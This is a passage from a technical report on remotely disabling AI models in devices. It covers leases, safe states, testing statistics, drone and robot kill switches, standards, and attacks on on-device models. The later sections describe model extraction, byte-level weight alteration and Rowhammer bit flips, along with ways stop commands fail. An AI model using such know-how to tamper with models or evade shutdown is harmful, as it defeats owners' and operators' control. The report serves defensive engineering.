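| 6 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 72 hours | 1 hour | 72 hours | 71 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |

More frequent renewal lets the fleet tolerate longer outages without delaying a stop, but it increases the server's load. With 140 million devices, daily renewal means about 1,600 requests per second and hourly renewal about 39,000. No value of r can keep the fleet running through an outage longer than L. If an operator wants to stop a stolen, disconnected device within six hours, a six-hour server failure will also stop all the others.

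This trade-off rules out short leases for many products. A television that needed weekly permission to run would stop working if a thief kept it offline, but it would also stop working for a buyer without internet access. A lease makes more sense for a rented delivery robot, whose operator has staff on call and loses little if the robot sits idle for a morning.

### The safe state

A disable command should also specify what the device does next. A photo app can close, because the photos are still there and the user can try again later. A device that moves, or that someone's health depends on, needs a safe state, meaning a condition it can reach and hold without the disabled model.

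| Device | Possible safe state |
|---|---|
| Photo app | Closed, with the photos unchanged |
| Camera guarding a saw | Saw off, operator alerted |
| Car with a driver | Assistance off, driver warned |
| Driverless car | Parked away from traffic |
| Drone | Landed at a suitable place |
| Insulin pump that uses a model to set doses | A fixed dose plan approved by a doctor, with an alarm |

Tesla's recall illustrates the choice for a car. Tesla reported that unexpected emergency braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. A stop command that made a car brake abruptly on a highway would create the same danger. Tesla instead turned off the faulty braking and warning functions, and drivers still had ordinary brakes. But they lost a safety feature for about a day and needed to know it was off. Tesla planned to send formal letters to owners on December 28, which would have been two months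 too late for that, so a car has to show such a change on its display immediately.

A driverless car has no driver to take over when a model is disabled, so it has to keep steering until it finds a place to stop. If the disabled model is the one that recognizes the road, another system has to guide the car. Manufacturers therefore need to install and verify a simpler fallback in advance, one that doesn't share the disabled model's flaw. Without such a fallback, it may be safer to let the flawed model finish the trip at low speed than to disable it at once.

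Whether a disable command is safe depends on when it takes effect. A drone can shut down immediately on the ground, but doing so above a crowd could be dangerous. The command can therefore distinguish "stop now" from "stop at the next safe opportunity", with a time limit for the second. A lease could also expire in midair, so before takeoff, a drone with a flight time of 40 minutes should check that its lease lasts at least that long, plus a reserve for landing.

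Switching off stationary equipment isn't always safe. Stopping a saw protects the worker beside it, but stopping the ventilation in a mine or the pump in a dialysis machine can injure someone. The engineers who know the equipment have to choose its safe state in advance, because an operator looking at a list of serial numbers can't work it out during an emergency.

### Turning a device back on

A disable function needs a way to re-enable devices, because operators disable some by mistake and repair others. On October 25, two days after the faulty release, Tesla turned the two safety features back on, but only in cars that had installed the corrected firmware. Its engineers had tested the corrected version overnight and could no longer reproduce the fault.

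The resume command for the camera should likewise specify the release that may run. Otherwise, a camera that had missed the update would restart the flawed model. The operator can send the command to a few cameras first and wait a day before sending it to the rest.

Apple took much longer because its problem was harder to define. A press freedom group quoted by the BBC had demanded that the news summaries stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No language model can meet that standard, and an Alan Turing Institute expert told the BBC that companies couldn't guarantee error-free output without human oversight. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that the feature returned to test versions in July 2025, six months after its removal. Users could now choose it separately for each category of app and report problems.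 News summaries appeared in italics with a label saying Apple Intelligence wrote them. Apple said it had improved the summaries, but the label and the choice also reduced the harm from the remaining mistakes. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the feature then came back in iOS 26.

Before restoring a device that was disabled as stolen, a company needs to check that the person asking owns it. Samsung offered to restore wrongly blocked televisions for customers who sent proof of purchase and a valid television license. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, who may have thrown the receipt away. Any company that disables products by serial number will eventually mistype one, so it should decide in advance how quickly it has to answer these requests.

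A device that only blocked a disabled model can restore it from the same files within seconds, but one that deleted the files, as Chrome does, has to download several gigabytes first. Deletion is worth the extra download when the files themselves are dangerous to keep, for example if an attacker could extract a harmful model and run it elsewhere. Blocking is usually enough for a model that merely makes mistakes.

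The disabled device must also still be able to receive the resume command. If a television shut down its network connection, Samsung couldn't lift the block remotely. The parts that check signatures, download updates and report the device's condition should therefore keep running when the model stops. On a battery-powered device, they may have to run on the remaining charge, so a disabled camera might connect once an hour instead of staying online.

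## How remote disable functions are tested

Samsung had apparently never used its television block before the looting of July 2021, so the block's first public test came during an emergency. To find faults before an emergency, a manufacturer has to disable working devices, measure what happens and then restore them.

### What a test measures

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Reach | The share of all targeted devices that stopped |
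| Time to stop | The median and the slowest percentiles |
| Persistence | Whether the device stays stopped after a restart, a factory reset and a reinstallation |
| Unauthorized commands | Whether the device rejects commands with a wrong key, an old number or another device's name |
| False activation | How often devices stop when nobody ordered it |
| Safe state | Whether the device reached the condition its engineers chose, and held it |
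| Recovery | The share of devices that run the right release again, and how long that took |

Testers have to measure reach against every device the operator wanted to stop, including those that are offline. If the operator wanted to stop 1,000 cameras and only the 900 that were online stopped, the reach is 90%.

An average stopping time can hide the devices that matter most, which are those that stop late or never. Suppose that of 100 cameras, 90 stop within five seconds, six more within an hour and three more within two days, while one never stops. The median is under five seconds. The 95th percentile, the time by which 95 cameras have stopped, can be as long as an hour, and the 99th can be two days. The average is undefined because one camera never stops. A tester could leave that camera out to calculate an average, but the result would describe only the 99 cameras that stopped.

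Timing should start when the operator decides to stop the devices, not when the server sends the command. The result then includes any delay in getting approval, such as when the only person who can approve the command is asleep.

A device that shuts down at the slightest doubt will do well on reach and badly on false activation, so a test report needs both figures.

### From one device to the fleet

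Suppose a company has a million security cameras in use. It can test its disable function in four stages:

1. One camera on a bench. The tester sends a valid stop command and times the result with an instrument that the camera doesn't control. The tester then tries commands that the camera should reject, such as one signed with the wrong key, one meant for another camera, and an old one sent again. After a successful stop, the tester restarts the camera, resets it and reinstalls its firmware, checking each time that the model stays off.
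2. A laboratory set that covers every combination of hardware and software still in use. With four camera types, six firmware versions and three models, there are up to 72 combinations. Testing each under five conditions takes 360 trials.
3. A small live group, perhaps 300 cameras that the company picks at random from its customers' homes, with the owners' consent. These cameras have weak Wi-Fi, full storage and other problems that a laboratory rarely reproduces.
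4. An announced drill. The company stops the function on all cameras, or on all those in one region, for a short time that it has published in advance.

The company should decide beforehand which results would end the test. An engineer can open a camera that can't recover in the laboratory, but if the same fault first appears during the drill, the company may have to replace thousands of cameras.

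Between the last two stages, the company can install a small dummy model that no feature uses and disable it on every camera. This tests the delivery of the command and the component that enforces it, without disabling any feature customers use. It doesn't test the safe state, because no feature depends on the dummy.

Customers whose cameras guard anything important need notice of the test so they can prepare. But notice also inflates the results, because some owners will charge and reconnect their cameras beforehand. The company can check for this by disabling the dummy model again, unannounced, on a random day about a month later.

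### Difficult conditions

Devices in use are often in a less convenient state than the one tested on the bench. The laboratory stage should therefore include at least four conditions, which the live group should also include where possible.

| Condition | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The tester disconnects the camera, issues the command and reconnects the camera three days later | The model stops at the first contact, or earlier if the camera has a lease that runs out |
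| Low on power | The command arrives when the battery is almost empty, and the camera dies seconds later | The model stays off after charging |
| Mid-update | The command arrives while the camera is installing firmware in its second slot | The model stays off in the new system, and also if the camera returns to the old one |
| Old version | The camera runs firmware from two years ago | The camera understands the command and accepts the key that signed it |

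An update can undo a stop if the new firmware looks for the stored command in a different place. Older firmware will reject genuine commands as forgeries if the company has replaced its command key since that version was released. The company then has to keep the old key for those cameras or update them before it can stop them.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose 300 cameras receive a stop command and all of them stop. The failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare fault can easily stay hidden in 300 trials. If each camera fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n cameras all stop is (1 - p) to the power of n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

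```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ 3 / n
        p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. If the true failure rate were 1%, about one test in 20 would still end with 300 successful stops. In a fleet of one million cameras, 1% is 10,000.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cameras in a fleet of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
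| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The formula doesn't apply if a tester repeats the whole test until it produces no failures and reports only the last attempt.

By the same arithmetic, a small test provides very little information about the slowest devices. The slowest of 300 stopping times has a 95% chance of reaching or exceeding the fleet's true 99th percentile, compared with only 11% for the slowest of 12.

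Testing for false activations requires counting operating time instead of commands. If 1,000 cameras run for 30 days and none stops by mistake, the test covers 30,000 camera-days. The 95% upper bound on the false-stop rate is then about 3/30,000, or one per 10,000 camera-days. At that rate, a fleet of one million cameras could have 100 false stops a day.

### Samples that mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are representative of the fleet. Suppose 2% of the million cameras, or 20,000, run old firmware that ignores the command. A company that tests 300 new cameras from its own warehouse will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 10,000 failures across the fleet, but at least 20,000 cameras would keep running.

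If the company instead drew 300 cameras at random from the whole fleet, the sample would contain six old ones on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about 0.2%. The company wouldn't need to know in advance which cameras will cause trouble.

Testing one camera 300 times is worse than testing 300 warehouse cameras, because it measures only whether that camera works consistently. A sample of 300 different cameras can also be unrepresentative if they share an office network or if their owners volunteered, since volunteers are probably more likely to install updates promptly. Stage three relies on volunteers whenever owners can decline, so the company should record who declined and compare their hardware and software with those of the people who agreed.

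Sales or registration records are a better source for the company's sample than a list of cameras that connected this week. The weekly list leaves out offline cameras, which are the hardest to stop. If the company picks 300 cameras from its records and ten never answer, it has to keep those ten in the calculation. Leaving them out gives 290 successful stops, no failures, and an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Counting all ten as failures gives an observed failure rate of 3.3% and an upper bound between 5% and 6%.

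The company can sample small but important groups separately. For example, if it ran 300 trials on the 20,000 old cameras with no failures, it could conclude that probably no more than about 200 of them would fail.

Even with a perfect sample, test results apply only to the day of the test. Tests run the day before Google's Chromecast certificate expired would have found nothing wrong unless the testers had set the clocks ahead. A company therefore has to repeat its tests, especially after it changes a key, a server or the format of its commands.

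### When a device doesn't answer

A camera that doesn't reply to a disable command may have stopped running the model. It may also have lost its connection while the model keeps running, or its battery may be empty, in which case it may resume work as soon as someone charges it.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a failure to stop that occurred early in testing. The researchers drove their robots by remote control and had to hold down a button to keep them moving. When a robot left radio range just before the stop command arrived, its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received. The operator could not tell this robot from one that had stopped and lost its connection.

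A reply from the device under test is better evidence than silence, but it isn't independent. Independent evidence comes from a source that would stay accurate even if the disable function failed. On a bench, this can be a meter on the motor's power line or a video with an accurate clock. For a phone, the tester can send the disabled model an ordinary request and measure whether the chip draws the extra power needed to run a model. In the field, attestation from protected hardware helps if it covers the model's current state and not just what the phone loaded at startup.

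Some devices won't respond whatever the operator does, but the operator can send technicians to inspect a random sample. Suppose 1,000 cameras don't respond after a drill, and technicians inspect 60 of them and find the model disabled on every one. By the 3/n rule, the model could still be running on up to 5% of the 1,000, or about 50 cameras. That may be acceptable for doorbells, but owners of dangerous machines would want technicians to inspect every one that doesn't respond.

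### The US Army's kill switch for drones

One of the more fully documented remote stops is a system the US Army Research Laboratory built for its own drone test flights. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes the hardware, code and tests. The laboratory's rules assigned each drone a safety observer and an operator who could take over. This becomes impractical when many drones are flying, and it may be hard to tell which one is misbehaving. The laboratory wanted one person to be able to stop a single drone or all of them, and it preferred a crash to a drone leaving the test area.

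Each drone carries an extra module with its own radio, processor and battery. A relay (an electrically controlled switch) connects the drone's battery to its flight controller. When the module receives a stop command, it opens the relay and the flight controller loses power. The module operates independently of the flight controller, so it works even if that computer has crashed.

The ground station has a switch for each of eight drones, plus one that stops all of them and another that re-enables them. It polls the modules between six and seven times a second to check that they are still responding. If a module misses 15 requests in a row, which takes a little over two seconds, its light on the ground station goes out.

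Marshall and Everson tested the system in three steps:

| Test | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Eight modules, with lights in place of the relays | Every module responded within a fraction of a second, but some confirmations arrived late |
| Field, short range | Two lights at 28 meters and one drone at 7 meters, on the ground with its rotors spinning | The flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but the rotors turned for about 2.5 seconds more |
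| Field, long range | Two lights at 28 meters and one in a truck, up to 664 meters away | The stop worked, with brief gaps in the signs of life until someone adjusted the antenna |

The rotors kept turning because the motors' speed controllers had a separate power supply. A test that measured only the relay would have missed this. The confirmations were late because the ground station's radio might receive only four of the replies when all eight modules replied at once. The modules themselves stopped on time, so an operator who relied on the lights would have thought some drones were still running. Repeating each reply mostly solves this. If each reply had an even chance of getting through, all 15 in a row would fail only about once in 33,000 cases.

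In the published code, the module sends the confirmation right after ordering the relay to open, without measuring whether the power is off. If the relay stuck, the operator would still see a confirmed stop. The module also doesn't store the stop command. Marshall and Everson recommend switching off a drone's individual stop signal once the confirmation arrives, to reduce radio traffic. If the module restarted after that, it would close the relay and restore power.

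The ground station has one revive switch for all the drones, so reviving one briefly revives them all. When the operator turns the switch off, any drone whose stop switch is still on loses power again. This does little harm with drones on the ground, because the flight controller starts up with its motors disarmed, but a machine that started by itself when power returned could injure someone.

The most important design choice is that the relay stays closed unless a command opens it, so a broken module or a weak signal can't make a working drone crash. But a drone that flies out of radio range can't receive the command, and drones flying away were a main reason for building the system. The radios' maker rates them for 28 kilometers with a clear line of sight, which leaves a good margin if that figure holds in practice.

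Marshall and Everson didn't test the system in flight, and they don't give the number of trials, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. They list flight tests as future work, along with a "soft kill" that would let the drone land under control. Their messages are one byte long, too short for a digital signature, so any protection against false commands has to come from the radio link. Uddin, Ahad and Kafi (2023) propose a switch for 16 drones in *Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation*. It includes an authorization step and can revive the drones individually or together.

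### Measurements on robots

Most other published measurements come from research robots. Figures for phones and cars are harder to find, and those from Tesla's 2021 recall are for a repair rather than a remote shutdown.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote emergency stop for a tracked rescue robot of the same name from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its parts cost about €83. A handheld sender transmits its state over three radio links, and if the robot receives nothing on any of them for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors. This is the opposite of the Army's choice, and it suits a robot that stands safely without power.

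The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 meters | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 meters | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 meters | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 meters | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 meters, slowest link only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

The first three averages are identical, but the longest delay behind the pillar is almost four times as long as with a clear view. Fabian and colleagues timed the return of power after a release, not its loss after a stop, to measure the radio transmission without the time the voltage takes to fall. The figures therefore don't include the time the robot needs to come to rest. They also come from one sender and one receiver, so even 5,000 switches don't show how a second set would perform.

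The slowest link sends about nine messages a second. If the robot had only this link and missed two messages in a row, it would go about 333 ms without receiving one. That is longer than the 300 ms limit, so the robot would stop even though no one had commanded it to. The two faster links make such false stops less likely.

A walking robot is harder to stop because it falls over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes tests on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that moved small cubes along a conveyor. Its safe state is standing still and keeping its balance, which requires power and working software. The team interrupted the connection three times in each of four ways, such as disconnecting an antenna or turning off the wireless access point. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3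 seconds and stayed upright.

Twelve trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. The 3/n rule gives 25% because it slightly overestimates the bound when there are few trials. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for most situations and left the rate of false stops to a later study. They also point out that stopping time depends on when the command is sent. A robot with both feet on the floor can stop quickly, but one in mid-step has to put its foot down first. A tester who always sends the command while the robot is standing will get times that are too short.

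The stopping time determines how far from the robot people have to be when they are detected. The international standard ISO 13855 assumes that a person walks at 1.6 meters per second, so a person covers about 2.1 meters in the 1.3 seconds of the slowest trial. The sensor that detects people has to be at least that far from the robot, plus a margin that depends on the sensor.

### What standards ask for

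A standard can require a device to have a function, or it can require someone to test that function and record the test. A company can meet the first kind of requirement with a disable function that it has never used on more than one device.

MANAGE 2.4 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers deactivation. Under this item, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organizations should have mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that don't perform as intended. The preceding item covers procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. Neither item sets a time limit or a share of devices to reach. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarizes the suggested action for MANAGE 2.4 in NIST's Playbook as applying protocols, resources and metrics to decisions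 about deactivation. NIST describes the Playbook's suggestions as voluntary and is currently revising the framework.

NIST has a more specific document for firmware, SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*. The final version, released in May 2018, gives guidelines for protecting firmware, detecting unauthorized changes and recovering from attacks. The May 2017 draft marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should".

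| Subject | Wording in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| An attack on the main firmware must not by itself make recovery impossible | Shall |
| The device can obtain an authentic copy of its firmware | Shall |
| The update process can block unauthorized returns to a version with a known weakness | Shall |
| The recovery process protects against such returns too | Should |
| An administrator can start a recovery | Should |
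| The device logs and reports recoveries | Should |

The draft is stricter about old versions in ordinary updates than in recovery. A device could meet every requirement and still let an attacker restore a flawed version by triggering a recovery. The requirements describe what a device must be able to do, so a buyer who wants evidence has to ask for test results separately. They cover firmware but not model files.

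Standards for industrial machines are older and more detailed. IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine:

| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power |

Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop must supplement other protection, such as guards and light barriers, not replace it. After an emergency stop, the machine must not restart by itself. Ding and colleagues tentatively compared their robot's stop to category 1, in which the machine is brought to a halt and its power is then cut, but they had not established whether the robot ever cuts its power.

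ISO 13849 also covers how reliable the stop is. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which an emergency stop has about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. To demonstrate this by trial alone, a tester would need about 400 million hours without a failure, or almost 47,000 years with one machine. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from data on each component, such as how many times a switch can operate before it wears out. The standard requires them to validate the result, and its second part sets out how.

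No such calculation exists for the humanoid robot. Ding and colleagues could account for the sensors and the controller that sends the command, but nobody has established a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot upright. Any device whose safe state depends on a model or other complex software has the same gap. More standards may follow. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in September would have NIST write some for controlling AI agents.

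### Offering a device the wrong version

A disable function does little good if the device later accepts the withdrawn model again. The tester should therefore try to install versions that the device ought to refuse.

| What the tester offers | Correct response | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Release 8 with a valid signature | Refuse, because the number is too low | Refused |
| Release 10 with a statement of currency that expired yesterday | Refuse, and report the expired statement | Installed |
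| Release 10 signed with a revoked key | Refuse, because of the key | Refused |
| Release 10 with one changed byte | Refuse, because the hash doesn't match | Refused |
| Release 10 with nothing wrong | Install | Installed |

Each of the first four offers has exactly one fault. If release 8 also had a revoked key, the camera might refuse it because of the key, and the tester wouldn't notice that the version counter didn't work. The test includes a correct release because otherwise a camera that refused everything would pass. The correct release goes last because installing it raises the counter.

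In this example, the camera accepted the expired statement. The tester should first check the camera's clock and, if it was wrong, repeat the test with the correct time. The tester then has to restore release 9, which may require a second camera because the counter blocks the first one from going back to that release.

A separate test with an expired certificate should confirm that the camera still accepts a model with a trusted timestamp from before the expiry date.

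An error message isn't enough evidence that the camera refused a file, because the camera may have replaced the existing one before reporting the problem. After offering each file, the tester should restart the camera and record the release it is running, the stored version number and the reason it reported for any refusal. The tester should then repeat the series offline and after a factory reset, which might erase the counter or the list of revoked keys.

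To get a revoked key for testing, the maker should create a separate key and revoke it. Products must never ship with that key trusted, or the maker could repeat the mistake behind PKfail.

MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalog of protections for embedded devices, warns that an attacker who can raise the version number stored in the counter may make the device unusable. The tester should therefore check that ordinary software on the camera can't raise or lower the number.

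In the last test, the tester starts a firmware recovery. Many devices keep a backup copy of their firmware, which may be as old as the device. The 2017 draft of NIST's guidelines warns that restoring a vulnerable version can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. The tester should record which version the camera starts after the recovery, how long it takes to install the current version, and whether the disabled model stays off in the meantime.

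## Security risks of devices outside central control

Remote disabling works only if the maker has working servers and keys, the device connects to those servers, and its software carries out signed commands. A stolen phone kept offline, a camera whose maker has gone out of business, and a language model downloaded to a laptop each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

The phone is a managed device that still has an operator, but an attacker controls its hardware or software. The camera is unsupported and no longer receives updates or commands. The laptop runs an open-weight model, which never had a central operator. Different checks remain available in each case.

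| | Managed device in hostile hands | Unsupported device | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature | Blocks altered firmware at the next start, unless the attacker can unlock the device or exploit a flaw | Blocks altered firmware, but the newest signed version may have known flaws | Protects the computer's firmware, not the model |
| Model signature | Works until the attacker controls the program that checks it | Works, but no corrected model arrives | Works only if the user chooses to check it |
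| Version check | Works if the attacker can't change the stored version number | Prevents a rollback, but finds nothing newer | Nobody can require a particular version |
| Attestation | Can reveal altered software to a server | Has no use once nobody checks the answers | Has no use unless a service asks for it |
| Remote disabling | Works if the device connects and the attacker can't alter the part that enforces the command | Ends when the maker turns off its servers, though a lease still expires | Doesn't exist for the model itself |

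One device can be in all three situations, such as a stolen, outdated camera on which the thief has installed an open-weight model.

### Copied models

The holder of a phone may be able to copy a model stored on it, whereas a model in a data center sends out only its answers. The developer can then lose the money it spent on training. Other users can also lose some protection, because an attacker with the weights can calculate which small changes to a picture will fool the model.

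*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies from 2019 to 2025 and gives figures for this effect. The tool REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real Android apps into a form that allows such calculations. Attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that could only send inputs and observe the answers.

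*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how apps protect their models. It covered 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese app stores. The researchers' software searched each app for known machine learning libraries and for files that looked like models, and found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone.

The software looked for encrypted models by measuring how random the bytes in each file were, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost 8, while most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) didn't protect their models at all, so anyone could copy them from the apps' installation files.

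Encryption often failed to protect models. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own devices and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They report extracting models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. They also traced 18 extracted models to 347 apps, which they say is 43% of all apps with protected models. Because 43% is lower, the 66% probably covers only the apps they ran, not every protected app in the collection.

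The study probably undercounted the apps with models. In a check, the software missed 30 of 219 apps known to use them. The 41% figure also describes apps from 2020, whose models mostly recognized faces, identity documents and bank cards, so it isn't an estimate for today's apps.

Newer studies measure different things, but they don't suggest the problem has gone away. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps, which yielded 16,500 extracted models. They note that more advanced methods, such as reading models from memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. A phone owner who wants to extract a particular model may therefore need more skill than the laboratory results imply.

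An attacker may be able to use a model without understanding it. DeMistify, a tool from 2024, finds the parts of an app that run its model and reuses them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), including some that used encryption or checked for a license.

Large companies leave models readable too. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) examined a Google component for Android that detects sensitive images on the phone, and recovered the model from its stored file without having to run it. In their November 2026 study of Apple's built-in models, Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights or other learned values in 368 of 1,137 model files and bundles (32%). The evidence was weak for 43 of the 281 separate weight files behind this count, because the part they sampled from each contained only one repeated value.

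Leaving a model's weights readable is sometimes reasonable. A model that ranks widgets on a home screen may have little commercial value, and if it were encrypted, the phone would have to decrypt it every time it loaded. A model that checks identity documents deserves more protection because a copy helps criminals make forgeries that pass.

### Altered models

Someone who can write to a device's storage may change the model instead of copying it. Agyemang and colleagues tried this on a virtual iPhone after suspending the seal on its system volume. They changed 16 of the 208 bytes in the weight file of an Apple model that predicts whether the phone should group events or show the most recent one. The model then gave a different answer for seven of eight test inputs and favored neither option on the eighth.

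The change lasted only until the next restart, which restored the seal and the model's original answers. An attacker would also need to control the startup process to make the change last. The researchers tested the model directly and did not observe any phone feature acting on a wrong prediction.

Some models are supposed to change on the device. The study found three Apple models, in 11 copies for different products, that the phone can retrain to suit its user. If the maker signed a hash of the complete model, this legitimate retraining would make the signature check fail. A maker can instead sign the original weights and keep personal changes in a separate file that only the operating system can write. The signature then covers most of the model, but not the personal changes.

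Attackers can also change the app and leave the model unmodified. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that altered how apps prepare images for their models. It worked on 82% of 320 apps, and checking the model file's signature would not have detected it. The attacker would still have to get the altered app onto a phone. Android doesn't accept an app signed with a different key as an update to the original, so a user would have to install it separately, perhaps from an unofficial store.

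The best-documented example on a household device is the Wyze Cam, an inexpensive security camera. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used a flaw in the camera's ordinary software to take full control of cameras they owned. They could then study the model that detects people and prepare attacks on it. Because this flaw wasn't in the model, a stronger check on the model alone wouldn't have kept them out.

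Wyze fixed the flaw in its V3 Pro camera in January 2024, before Tracey and colleagues could report it. The researchers kept using the flaw because they hadn't updated their own camera. In March, Wyze released a new camera, the V4, with the same flaw, and fixed it after the researchers reported it. A version counter can't prevent an old flaw from returning in a new product like the V4, which has its own firmware. The maker has to track which products share code and test each of them for old flaws.

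The research also shows why it's hard to list the models on a device. On the older V3, the detection model was part of a program library, so a search for separate model files would have missed it. The V3 Pro had six separate model files, but it kept working after the researchers deleted them, so it apparently didn't use them. An operator who records model files by name could therefore list unused files and miss the model the device actually runs.

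### Flipped bits in memory

Checking a model's signature when it loads doesn't detect later changes in working memory. This memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and a fault or an attack can change a 0 to a 1. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that it disturbs the charges in neighboring rows. The attack doesn't change the stored file, so the file's signature remains valid.

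The damage depends on which bit changes. A common 16-bit format for weights uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (e) and ten for the fraction (f). For ordinary values, the size of the weight is:

```
weight = 2^(e - 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

original weight:                 e = 01110 = 14, f = 0    0.5
lowest fraction bit flipped:     e = 01110 = 14, f = 1    0.500488
highest exponent bit flipped:    e = 11110 = 30, f = 0    32,768
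```

The change to the fraction is too small to matter, but the change to the exponent makes the weight 65,536 times as large. A model multiplies weights by its inputs and adds up the results, so a weight of 32,768 can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Later layers receive the wrong sum and pass the error on. A language model might then produce nonsense, or a camera might give every picture the same label.

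Most random flips do less harm, because only one bit in 16 is the highest exponent bit. An attacker who can influence which bit flips is more dangerous than a random fault, but must first run a program on the device and find vulnerable memory.

Compression limits the damage if a model stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number, because flipping one bit changes the weight by at most half of the available range. However, such models often store a scale factor shared by a group of weights, for example 32 of them, in the 16-bit format above. Flipping one bit of that scale factor can multiply the values of all 32 weights.

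Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. It is standard in servers, but many inexpensive devices lack it. A device can also hash the weights in memory at intervals and reload them from the signed file if the hash has changed. This takes little computation on a camera with a 50 MB model, but on a phone with several gigabytes of weights, it makes more sense to check a few portions at a time while the phone is charging.

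### What encryption and protected hardware stop

Encryption protects a model from someone who has only the stored file, but not from someone who controls the running device, because the device must decrypt the weights to use them. *Breaking SafetyCore* explains that such a person can capture the model as the app loads it. Downloading the model for each use instead of storing it doesn't prevent this either.

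Protected hardware goes further by keeping the weights in memory that the ordinary operating system can't read. This can be expensive, since a whole language model would need six to seven times as long per token there, by the AttestLLM estimate. A cheaper option is to put only the most valuable layers there. If a tenth of the work takes 6.5 times as long and the rest is unaffected, the total is:

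```
0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 1.55
```

The model would take 55% longer, plus the time needed to move data in and out of the protected area. Simulated tests of protected virtual machines on Arm suggest that newer processors may reduce this slowdown.

| Protection | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | Copying from storage or from the app's installation file | Copying from memory by someone who controls the device | Decryption at each load, and a key to protect |
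| Some layers in protected hardware | Copying a complete model from ordinary memory | Imitation of the model from its answers | A moderate delay |
| Whole model in protected hardware | Copying or changing any weights from the ordinary operating system | Imitation, and flaws in the protected hardware | A long delay on many current devices |

An attacker can still imitate the model by querying it like any other user, collecting many inputs and answers, and using them to train a substitute that behaves similarly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a test on ten real apps in which attacks prepared on such substitutes worked 67% of the time on average. Request limits slow this process, but a phone's owner can often get around a limit that only the phone enforces.

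In a 2024 survey cited in the review, Huckelberry and colleagues judged several strong protections, even ordinary encrypted connections, too demanding for small microcontrollers. They found secure boot and hardware memory locks practical. For a simple sensor, preventing altered software from starting is therefore more realistic than hiding the model from its owner.

Research has concentrated on protecting developers' property. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack studies concern model theft, but half of the defenses address it. About a third of the attack studies concern inputs designed to fool a model, and none of the defenses addresses those. A person who relies on a camera to recognize an intruder probably cares more about inputs that fool the model than about its theft.

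### Devices without support

When a maker stops supporting a camera, the signature on its last firmware stays valid, and the camera starts as before. If researchers later find a flaw, nobody will fix it. The version counter may even prevent the owner from returning to an older release without the flaw. The camera's list of revoked keys also stops changing, so the camera will accept a key stolen after support ends.

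The number of unsupported devices depends on how long people keep them after support ends. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras a year, supports each for five years, and customers use them for eight. After eight years, 800,000 cameras are in use and 300,000 of them have no support. If the company extends support to seven years, the number of unsupported cameras falls to 100,000.

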